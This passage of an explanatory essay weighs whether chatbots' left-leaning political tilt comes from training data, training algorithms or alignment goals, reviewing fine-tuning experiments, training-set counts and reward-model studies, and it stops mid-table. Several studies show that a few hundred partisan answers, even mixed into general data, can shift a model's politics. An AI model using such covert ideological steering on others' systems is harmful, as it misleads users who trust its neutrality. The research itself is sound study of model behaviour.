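# Fine-tuning language models left and right: does it show that political tilt comes from the data?

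## Fine-tuning, political tilt and the three claims in dispute

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and most of these chatbots lean the same way on contested political questions. Tilt means a consistent lean in a model's answers to contested political or cultural questions, relative to a stated reference point, such as the centre of a parliament or the answers to a national survey.

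Further training can change a language model's political tilt. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on left-leaning magazines, books and machine-written answers, and another copy on right-leaning ones. Each copy was trained on a little over 30,000 snippets of text. On political questionnaires, the two copies scored on opposite sides of the spectrum. Some people read results like this as proof that training algorithms are politically neutral, and that the left-of-centre tilt of most chatbots comes from the data their makers chose. Judging that reading requires knowing what goes into a chatbot and at which stage.

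### How a chatbot is made

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its numerical weights so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany, as if the text were a quiz.

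Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer questions. Developers collect example questions with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. According to Lambert, the standard recipe of the early ChatGPT period, which OpenAI set out with its InstructGPT model in 2022, needed about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of which came from other language models.

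In preference optimisation, raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Some methods train the chatbot directly on these pairs. Others first train a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers as the raters would, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Leading developers now run many rounds of such training and add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

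The supervised stage has the simplest mathematics, and most opposite fine-tunes rely on it. For one example, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

L(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ)

where x is the question, y is the example answer, θ stands for the model's weights, and p is the probability that the model currently gives to that answer. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the same expression as an average over the whole dataset. If the model gives the example answer a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at certainty it is zero.

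No term in this formula represents a political value. For example, if the question is whether the state should raise the minimum wage, the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to whichever answer is in the dataset, "yes" or "no". Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text.

The formula alone doesn't make the procedure neutral, because it contains p, which depends on the model's earlier training. Suppose the model starts by giving the "yes" answer a probability of 0.2 and the "no" answer 0.02. To raise either one to a half, training must multiply the first probability by 2.5 and the second by 25. The same number of training steps on mirror-image data could therefore shift two copies of the model by different amounts. The loss also covers only the example answers, so the formula doesn't determine how training on the minimum wage will affect replies about immigration. That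 depends on how the model connects the two subjects. A finished chatbot has usually also been through preference optimisation, where the losses take other forms.

Small research groups can now run these experiments because fine-tuning has become cheap. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the most popular method, low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the working matrix becomes W + BA. Training changes only B and A. In GPT-3 a matrix can measure 12,288 entries on a side, or about 151 million entries in all. At rank two (the rank is the narrow dimension of the thin matrices), B and A together have 49,152. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.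 Hu and colleagues reduced the trainable share of GPT-3's parameters to as little as 0.01%, with the same log-probability objective as before. Left and right copies made this way share all the original weights and differ only in B and A.

### Where the inputs end and the algorithm begins

Inputs are everything people supply to training: pretraining text, example answers, raters' judgments and written guidelines. The training algorithm is the loss function and the update rule, considered apart from any inputs. The two are easy to separate in a supervised run on human-written answers, but other kinds of training require some decisions about which category something belongs in.

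Instructions to raters count as inputs, even if the model never sees them, because they shape the judgments that the model learns from. Rozado lists these instructions among the possible unintended causes of the tilt. A developer's written guidelines for how its assistant should behave are also inputs, whether human raters or another model applies them. A guideline against demeaning minorities, for example, expresses a goal of the developer, so a critic who attributes the tilt to such goals is also attributing it to an input, though one the developer may not want to remove.

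Answers taken from another chatbot are also training data, but they reflect that chatbot's own training. Rozado wonders whether ChatGPT's political lean spread to its rivals this way, but doubts that this could explain the lean in all of them.

A reward model depends on inputs, an algorithm and a starting point. The raters' comparisons are the inputs, and the fitting procedure is the algorithm. The starting point is usually a language model, which is itself the product of earlier inputs and an earlier algorithm. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows why the starting point should be counted separately. It describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. Given a prompt to name the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward model built from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of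 "Love", and the one built from Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". The difference between the two families reappeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings. It evidently did not come from the raters, though it is not a difference between left and right.

The last awkward case is the penalty for leaving the earlier model. Reward training can ruin a chatbot if it chases high scores too far, so developers usually hold it back. In Lambert's notation, slightly simplified, training maximises

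average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the model before this stage, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the restraint. The penalty is part of the algorithm and names no value either. Its effect depends entirely on p₀. In the exact solution, which Christian and colleagues write out, the new probability of an answer is proportional to p₀(y | x) · exp(r/β), with r for the reward (they define β the other way up). Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the ratio they had before. If the earlier model gave a left-leaning answer three times as often as a right-leaning one, and the reward model scores both the same, the ideal result of training preserves the three-to-one ratio. A politically blank formula can hand down a tilt that it did nothing to create.

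### How researchers measure tilt

Studies of political tilt in language models commonly use three measures. The Political Compass test is a public quiz of 62 propositions that places the taker on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. OpinionQA, which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses questions from the Pew Research Center's American opinion surveys and compares the distribution of a model's answers with the answers of real groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. When a model replies in free text, researchers often use a second model to label the stance. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to label replies as support, neutral or oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its labels by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

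None of these is a clean measure, since scores can change with the wording of a question or with who appears to be asking it. Still, recent audits mostly find that models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass test and two sets of Pew questions. All six scored left of centre on every instrument. On 1,540 survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans 57 to 63% of the time, a modest lean. Peng, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, found most of 43 models on the left or centre-left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, and the eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, by a margin that chance could explain. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026),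 in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested how far prompts could move seven models, and they treat the clustering of models on the libertarian left as an established finding of earlier work.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared 66 models with 184 members of the Swiss National Council on a voter questionnaire, and the models clustered to the left of the chamber's centre. But when he gave flagship models summaries of 48 real Swiss referenda and asked for a vote, most of them agreed more with the centre parties than with the left. "Left of centre" is therefore a fair short description of how most chatbots answer questionnaires, but a weaker guide to how they would decide a concrete case.

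### Three claims that are easy to run together

Fine-tuning language models left and right bears on three claims. The steerability claim is that changing the data alone can move a model to either side. The neutrality claim is that the training algorithm treats opposite political directions alike. The origin claim is that their inputs caused the tilt of today's chatbots. Only the steerability claim follows more or less directly from successfully fine-tuning models in both directions.

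Suppose a model agrees with half of a list of left-wing proposals. A researcher trains one copy on a thousand answers in favour of such proposals and another on a thousand mirror-image answers against them. The first copy ends up agreeing with 90% of the list and the second with 35%. The data alone put the copies on opposite sides, so the steerability claim holds. Yet the first copy moved 40 points and the second only 15. The starting model may have had some hidden readiness to move left. But if the imbalance returns with every starting model and every well-matched dataset the researcher tries, and disappears when she changes the update rule, then the neutrality claim is false for the original algorithm, while the steerability claim still holds.

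Suppose a company's text, example answers, ratings and guidelines favour neither side, but its preference algorithm exaggerates small accidental differences, and the finished chatbot agrees with 70% of the list. An outsider can still fine-tune that chatbot to 90% or to 10%. The steerability claim holds again, but the origin claim is false because the inputs did not produce the tilt. Showing that fine-tuning can change a chatbot's tilt therefore does not show where the original tilt came from.

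Rozado's paper leaves the origin of the tilt undetermined. He tested five base models and found them close to the political centre, which seems to suggest that the tilt arises after pretraining. He did not draw that conclusion, because the base models gave unusable answers 42% of the time, and on a sample of their replies his own reading matched the automatic judge's in only 56% of cases. He also allows that pretraining text could create a lean that appears only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

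All sides of the dispute accept the steerability claim. They disagree about the other two, and about what would follow if those were true.

One position holds that the tilt comes from the training data and that the algorithm is neutral. Its supporters usually cite Rozado's paired models, although he does not assert the whole position himself. Their other main evidence comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues' *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), which counts left-leaning and right-leaning documents in the training sets of open models.

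Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher in AI ethics, attributes the tilt to alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour fit human values. He argues that the usual goals of alignment, such as avoiding harm, have political content, so a model that meets them will lean left.

A third position, represented by Bhatia and colleagues, is that the outcome depends on the algorithm and the model's starting point as well as the data. In their experiments, different preference algorithms produced different values from the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherited a bias toward love or freedom from their base models, which is evidence that the starting point matters.

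## The case that training data decide the tilt

The argument from data starts with a controlled comparison. A researcher copies one model, trains the copies on different political text with the same loss and settings, and asks them all the same questions. Only the data differ, so any consistent difference between the copies' answers must come from the data. Supporters add that the loss formula has no political term, and that the text companies train on contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. They conclude that the same procedure would have produced right-leaning chatbots from right-leaning text.

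Most of the experiments behind this argument date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that their developers have since replaced. Later work confirmed the central result but revised the often-cited finding that base models appear neutral.

### From RightWingGPT to a matched pair

David Rozado, of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, built the first well-known example in February 2023. He had given ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires, 14 of which placed its answers on the left, and he wanted a model with the opposite views. A post on an economics blog, Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), quotes his description of the design. He started from Davinci, a GPT-3 model that shared a recent ancestor with ChatGPT. He trained it to favour low taxes, free markets, traditional families, military intervention and patriotism, and to accept some loss of civil liberties for protection from crime and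 terrorism. These views were roughly the opposite of ChatGPT's answers on a chart with an economic and a social axis.

Rozado needed very little material. In *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2023) counts 354 right-leaning answers to questionnaire items and 224 longer answers, which he curated by hand. He then used another OpenAI model to rephrase the questions and enlarge the set. The brief doesn't give a final total, but an earlier post by Rozado, quoted at length in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, gives 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers. That post counts 489 longer answers instead of 224. Both accounts put the computing cost of trials, training and testing under $300.

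RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers to questionnaires that Rozado had kept out of the training set. Political questionnaires tend to cover the same issues, though, which weakens the test. Rozado also compared RightWingGPT with ChatGPT rather than with a left-wing model trained the same way, and ChatGPT differed from it in much more than political text.

In a 2024 paper, Rozado fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with two passes through its training text. He trained LeftWingGPT on magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and on excerpts of books by writers such as Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz. He trained RightWingGPT on magazines such as *National Review* and *The American Conservative*, and on excerpts of books by writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. Each set also included answers to political questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from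 that side's perspective. The left-leaning set had 34,434 snippets and 7.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the right-leaning set had 31,848 snippets and 6.8 million tokens. The two sets are similar in size and kind, but an *Atlantic* essay has no exact counterpart in *National Review*.

He trained a third copy, DepolarizingGPT, to combine the views of both sides. He used 14,293 snippets (17.1 million tokens) from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, from Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics*, and from machine-written answers based on the same principles. On four questionnaires with two axes each, it scored nearer the centre than the left-trained and right-trained copies, and the seven other questionnaires gave similar results. This supports the data argument by showing that text can move a model to a moderate position as well as to the left or right.

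Rozado points out that a test-taker can score near the centre either by holding moderate views throughout or by giving left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. He thought the first explanation fitted DepolarizingGPT and the second fitted the five base models he tested, whose scores hardly differed from what random answers would produce. This is a further reason not to take the base models' near-centre scores as a sign that pretraining leaves a model neutral.

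Rozado's next study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), weakens that reading further. It added three measures based on open-ended text. Rozado compared the models' wording with two-word phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, had another model judge the slant of their policy recommendations, and measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. Base models leaned mildly left on all three measures and scored near the centre only on the questionnaires, where Rozado suspects that incoherent answers had blurred the results. Every base model was still less tilted than every chatbot in his combined ranking, so on his measures the tilt grew after pretraining, but it probably began during pretraining.

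The 2025 study also retested LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and both leaned as intended on every measure. But LeftwingGPT used many more Democratic than Republican phrases, while RightwingGPT favoured Republican phrases only slightly. Rozado suggests that LeftwingGPT may be more partisan, or that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget".

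### Same questions, opposite answers

A cleaner comparison would give both copies the same questions and change only the answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset for *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They started with Pew survey questions on six topics (guns and crime, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science). From these, GPT-4 generated about 6,000 new questions, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They told GPT-4 not to mention political labels, so the political leaning shows in the values and arguments of each answer. On whether buyers should need a licence for any gun, for example, the left-leaning answer compares guns to cars, and the right-leaning one appeals to the Second Amendment.

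They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 questions from one topic, with answers from only one side. Before training, they removed any question that also touched on one of the other five topics, so that they could measure cross-topic generalisation, meaning a shift on topics absent from the fine-tuning data.

To score a model, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label each of its replies as left, neutral or right. The labels count as −1, 0 and 1, so the score is

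S = share of right-leaning replies − share of left-leaning replies

and runs from −1 to 1. A model that gives 60% left-leaning, 10% neutral and 30% right-leaning replies scores −0.3. The shift is the score after training minus the baseline, so it can run from −2 to 2. Three human annotators checked a sample of the labels, and their agreement with GPT-4 was between 0.70 and 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

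The table shows Llama-2-7B's scores on the topic it was trained on, calculated from the published shares of labels. It also shows the scores of the training answers, which GPT-4 labelled in the same way.

| Topic | Baseline | After left training | Left answers themselves | After right training | Right answers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and crime | −0.06 | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
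| Economy | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.96 | −0.98 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.70 | −0.71 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In every row, the trained model scores within 0.02 of its training answers, which is about the strongest evidence there is that the data decide the tilt. The right-trained copies reached only 0.34 to 0.51 on gender, race and science because GPT-4 had written much milder right-leaning answers on those topics. When GPT-4 labelled its own answers, it rated only 43% of the right-wing ones on gender as right-leaning, 53% on race and 35% on science. It rated 71% of the left-wing answers on science as left-leaning, and at least 97% on every other topic. A researcher who looked only at the models could easily have mistaken this difference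 in the data for an effect of the algorithm.

Llama-2-7B may also match its data partly because it remembered the answers, since the test questions on a topic apparently included the ones used for training. GPT-3.5 doesn't match its data as closely. After training on right-leaning answers, it scored 0.69 on race and 0.49 on gender, well to the right of the answers it learned from (0.50 and 0.35). Both models learned from the same data, so something else must explain the difference. It could be the starting model or the training settings, since Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on their own machines for three passes and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service for two. The test prompt, which asked for a reply with a "distinct political ideology", may also have drawn a sharper reply from one model than from the other.

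Memorizing the training answers can't explain the shifts on topics the models hadn't trained on. GPT-3.5 began at −0.52 on science and scored about 0.35 after training on right-leaning answers about race. The same training took it from −0.78 to 0.84 on the economy. Llama-2-7B usually moved in the intended direction too, but less far. In one exception, training on right-leaning answers about immigration moved it slightly left on guns, from −0.06 to −0.25.

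To check that the models had not just learned phrases that GPT-4 labels as partisan, Chen and colleagues gave them the Political Compass test and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet label the replies. Every trained copy still moved toward the intended side. Depending on the training topic, the left-trained copies of Llama-2-7B shifted by 0.52 to 0.71 and the right-trained ones by 0.03 to 0.34. GPT-3.5 generally shifted more after right training (0.63 to 0.89) than after left training (0.35 to 0.65).

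Two further experiments tested how little political material is enough to shift a model. Both trained Llama-2-7B on answers about gender. In the first, 100 left-leaning answers brought the model's scores on the economy and race close to −1, and 100 right-leaning ones moved it markedly to the right on both topics. In the second, the researchers mixed 1,000 political answers into Alpaca, a general-purpose set of 52,000 instructions and answers, so roughly one example in fifty was political. The model still moved substantially toward the side those answers favored. A real training set could include such a small share of political answers by accident, so this result is more relevant to ordinary chatbots than the results of training on political answers alone.

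The control run is more relevant still, because training on Alpaca alone, which Chen and colleagues had chosen as a neutral filler, moved the model to the left. They suggest that Alpaca contains some political content. If so, a developer could give a chatbot a left-leaning tilt without deliberately choosing any political examples. But training on Alpaca also teaches a model to answer questions clearly, and this may have brought out a lean it already had from pretraining. One test would be to remove every political example from Alpaca and train again. If the model still moved left, Alpaca's political content could not be the cause.

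### Writing both sides by machine

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) extended the comparison to preference optimisation in *PoliTune*. They used two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained them with low-rank adaptation to reduce the computing resources needed.

The researchers took posts from Truth Social for the right and from Democratic-leaning Reddit communities for the left. A larger model, Llama3-70B, rated each post from 0 to 3 for how clearly it expressed the wanted ideology, and the researchers used these ratings to filter the posts. For each remaining post, Llama3-70B wrote an instruction that the post could answer. Because social media posts are often badly written, it also wrote a tidier answer in line with the ideology, along with a matching answer from the opposing side. This produced triplets of an instruction,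 a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

The prompt in one right-leaning triplet is about how to make sure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends checking several outlets against each other, and names the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC. The final sets contained 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning triplets.

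Agiza and colleagues trained on these triplets with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For an instruction x with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log(p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)) − log(p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

where p and p₀ are again the current and the earlier model, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were at the start. Agiza and colleagues set β, the strength of the restraint, to 0.1.

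The researchers measured the effect with the Political Compass test and with a few direct prompts, such as one asking for the model's opinion of Donald Trump. GPT-4 scored the answers to these prompts from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Training on each preference set moved the models toward the intended side, though the paper shows this mostly in charts and gives few exact figures. The same happened when the models were trained on the original posts paired with machine-written instructions. But when they were trained on the text alone, without instructions, their positions on the Political Compass barely approached the target. Evidently, political content must be in a suitable form to change how a model answers questions. This is consistent with the view that the data decide the tilt, since the form of the text is part of the data, but it means that counting left-wing and right-wing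 documents gives only a rough idea of their effect.

The sample replies in *PoliTune* also show a less consistent tilt than its charts. A left-trained copy of Mistral-7B described itself as a libertarian who believed in the rule of law when asked for its ideology. But when asked about public education, the same copy called it a fundamental right, while the right-trained copy called it a joke.

### Does the algorithm treat both sides alike?

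These experiments establish the steerability claim about as firmly as experiments on a few models can. Data alone moved GPT-3, GPT-3.5, Llama-2, Llama 3 and Mistral models to the side the researchers chose, under two kinds of training loss. Testing the neutrality claim, however, requires fine-tuning copies of several starting models on left and right data of equal strength, then comparing how far each copy moved.

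None of the paired studies fully meets these conditions. Rozado's two sets came from different authors, Agiza and colleagues drew theirs from different websites, and the right-leaning answers in Chen and colleagues' set were milder than the left-leaning ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, however, the same data moved Llama-2-7B further left than right on the Political Compass test, and GPT-3.5 further right than left. An algorithm with a simple built-in left-wing bias should have moved both models further left than right. The reversal suggests that any such bias is weaker than the influence of the starting model and the settings. It does not show that the algorithm is neutral, because the rival view predicts a strong interaction between the algorithm and the starting model.

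When DPO training begins, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, whatever the model's politics. If a researcher swaps the preferred and rejected answers in every triplet, the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) reverses exactly, so the first step toward the right is the opposite of the first step toward the left. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this symmetry because its loss depends on the probability the model already assigns to the example answer, and because training on either side's answers also teaches things the two sides share, such as length and tone.

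Even with DPO, the symmetry applies only to the weights, and only at the first step. Equal and opposite changes to the weights needn't produce equal and opposite changes in a model's answers, and after the first step the two copies are different models, so their later steps needn't mirror each other. Agiza and colleagues could have measured the difference in *PoliTune* by swapping the two answers in each of their right-leaning triplets and training a left-leaning copy on exactly the same text. They used separate sets because they wanted to show that steering works rather than compare its strength in the two directions.

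### What open training sets contain

The origin claim is about how existing models got their tilt, which a new fine-tune can't settle. Rozado leaves open whether pretraining or fine-tuning causes the tilt, and he warns against reading his results as evidence that companies deliberately put political views into their models. He thinks the tilt could be accidental. For instance, a model might extend cultural norms that aren't openly political to political questions. In his 2025 study he uses the fine-tuning results only to argue that a left-leaning tilt "is not inevitable", which is a fair inference from the steerability claim.

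More direct evidence comes from the text that models trained on. The largest companies don't publish theirs, but some developers of open models do. Ceron and colleagues examined the data behind three open models whose training sets don't overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. For OLMo 3, they could also examine the supervised and preference data used after pretraining. They drew random samples, leaving out sections of code and mathematics and keeping only English text. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties.

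| Training set | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
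| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Only about 5% of the pretraining text is political, and about 2.5% of the text used afterwards. But left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set, and the imbalance is greatest in the data used to train the model as an assistant. Classification errors probably don't explain this. On a hand-labelled sample from the Dolma corpus, the classifier found 89% of the right-leaning documents but only 81% of the left-leaning ones, and its right-leaning labels were wrong more often. If its error rates were the same on the full samples, the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents are higher than those in the table.

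Ceron and colleagues then compared the politics of the data with the politics of the models. They chose eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, welfare and migration. For each issue they defined the stance of a training set as

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support more welfare spending and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. To measure a model's stance they used 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. They put each statement in 72 different ways and sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement, so that a model could not earn a strong score through an accident of wording. The stances in the data and in the models had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step.

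The same pattern appeared in most of the base models, which is the best single piece of evidence that the tilt comes from the data. A base model has not been trained on raters' judgments, example answers or written guidelines, so pretraining text is its only political input. If its answers support environmental protection more firmly than free markets, and that text does too, the text is the obvious explanation. This also fits Rozado's 2025 measurements, in which base models leaned mildly left when generating open-ended text.

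A correlation still can't show how much of the tilt the text explains, because it measures whether two sets of stances rise and fall together, not how strong they are. If an algorithm exaggerated every stance in its data by half, it would cause part of the tilt without changing the correlation. With only eight issues, one or two can also have a large influence on the result. And because the pretraining sets had very similar stances on all eight, the study had no right-leaning corpus to compare them with.

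A more decisive experiment would pretrain the same model several times on text with different political balances. This is expensive, and researchers have mostly tried it on a small scale. Chen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, who found that models trained on partisan text took on its slant. According to *PoliTune*, such experiments used much smaller models than those behind modern chatbots. They support the idea that pretraining text can create a tilt, but they can't show how much of it remains after the later stages of training in a large commercial model.

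If other language models wrote most of the supervised data behind OLMo 3, as they did for Tülu 3, the ratio of six to one may partly reflect the tilt of older chatbots. The origin claim would still hold for OLMo 3, because the data would still be an input to it, but it wouldn't explain how the older chatbots came to lean left. Their makers, unlike OLMo's, haven't published the data that would help to answer this.

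Tests of recent chatbots suggest that pretraining text is not the whole explanation. In 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six leading models, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Even models marketed as conservative leaned left. That last result fits the data explanation if every company starts from much the same web text and marketing a model as conservative does little to change what it learned from that text. But shared web text can't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models differ so much. The choices each company made after pretraining are likelier causes.

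## The case that alignment goals themselves lean left

After pretraining, a company has to decide how its assistant should behave. Thilo Hagendorff thinks these decisions make a left-wing tilt unavoidable. Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, claims that any system trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". His argument has four steps:

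1. Developers train models to be harmless and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and honesty means following the best evidence or the consensus of experts.
3. These goals match the priorities of the left. The right also cares about loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out.
4. A model that meets the developers' goals will therefore lean left.

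He concludes that researchers who treat the tilt as a defect are arguing against alignment, whether they mean to or not. He thinks real neutrality would imply moral relativism or indifference to harm.

It is hard to dispute that a company takes a side in some political arguments when it trains its chatbot not to demean minorities. The claim that alignment must make a model left-leaning is much stronger, because it means that no reasonable way of pursuing harmlessness and honesty could leave a model in the centre or on the right.

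### Who decides what counts as harm

Training formulas no more mention harm or honesty than they mention left or right. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the standard one for reward models, the probability that answer A beats answer B:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers. Training raises this probability whenever the raters preferred A. If a developer swapped the labels, the same formula would produce a reward model that favours insults or falsehoods.

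Harmlessness and honesty are therefore inputs, and Hagendorff's position is a version of the origin claim. His main difference from people who blame the training data is that he thinks developers can't fix the inputs without giving up on alignment.

He says the tilt begins after pretraining and cites Rozado's 2024 paper, which left that question open. His argument could still hold despite the mild left lean that Rozado later found in base models, since it requires only that alignment push models further left.

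The comparison of left and right values draws on work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, who sort moral concerns into foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberals mostly stress care and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly. Hagendorff acknowledges that a "right-wing alignment" could emphasise community, authority and sacredness, but replies that current work on alignment doesn't consider those values. That may be a fair description of the guidelines he cites, but it only shows that developers chose one set of goals when they could have included others, such as respect for tradition.

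He might answer that such a model would be less harmless, but that depends on who can be harmed. On abortion, one side sees harm to a woman denied a choice, and the other sees the taking of a human life. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle the question until somebody decides whether harm to a fetus counts, which is most of what the two sides dispute.

Reward models built from human preferences don't all rank the moral foundations alike either. Christian and colleagues tested ten of them with a dictionary of words for each foundation. When the prompts asked for the greatest thing ever, the reward models built from Llama ranked words for authority and fairness higher than those built from Gemma did, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Relative to the other, each family favored a supposedly liberal foundation and at least one supposedly conservative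 one. The results were less clear when the prompts asked for the worst thing, so this is only modest evidence that learning from human preferences doesn't impose a single moral ordering.

Some evidence favours Hagendorff. Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, asked models to answer moral questionnaires as people with different politics would. The models matched real people poorly, especially conservatives, which he attributes to alignment. Barmettler found that flagship models from 19 families agreed with one another on 92.3% of a Swiss voter questionnaire, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party. Either shared alignment goals or shared web text would explain this uniformity.

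### Training a model only on truth

Hagendorff's claim that honesty pushes models left relies on an experiment in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024). They wanted to separate truthfulness from the other goals of alignment. Ordinary preference data mix these goals together, so a tilt in a reward model could come from any of them.

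The researchers used four datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, FEVER contains claims drawn from Wikipedia about people and things, and SciQ contains science questions. The fourth contains 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one and trained reward models to score the true one higher. They started from three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size five times, on different splits of the data.

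Before training, the researchers searched the datasets for political content and removed what they found. The removed items made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and included 35 SciQ items on climate change.

The measure of tilt uses 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement favours investment in clean energy because it creates jobs, and the right-leaning one objects that subsidies distort the market. A reward model leans left on this measure if it gives the left-leaning statements a higher average score than the right-leaning ones.

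The models leaned left in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left. The largest of them leaned the most, but the three also differed in their training data.

This result is surprising, and Fulay and colleagues tested whether style could explain it. False statements and right-leaning statements might, for example, both use "not" more often. They used a simple word-counting model that can pick up style but little else. When trained on the machine-written facts, this model showed much the same lean as the Pythia models, so style probably explains the tilt for that dataset. It didn't explain the tilt for the other three datasets, where at least eight of the nine combinations lean left for some other reason.

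Hagendorff suggests that the reason is scientific consensus on issues such as climate and public health. The breakdown by topic doesn't fit this explanation well. Fulay and colleagues ran a regression that estimates a general lean and an adjustment for each topic, and the table shows the sum of the two. A negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher. Reward scores have no natural unit, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

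| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
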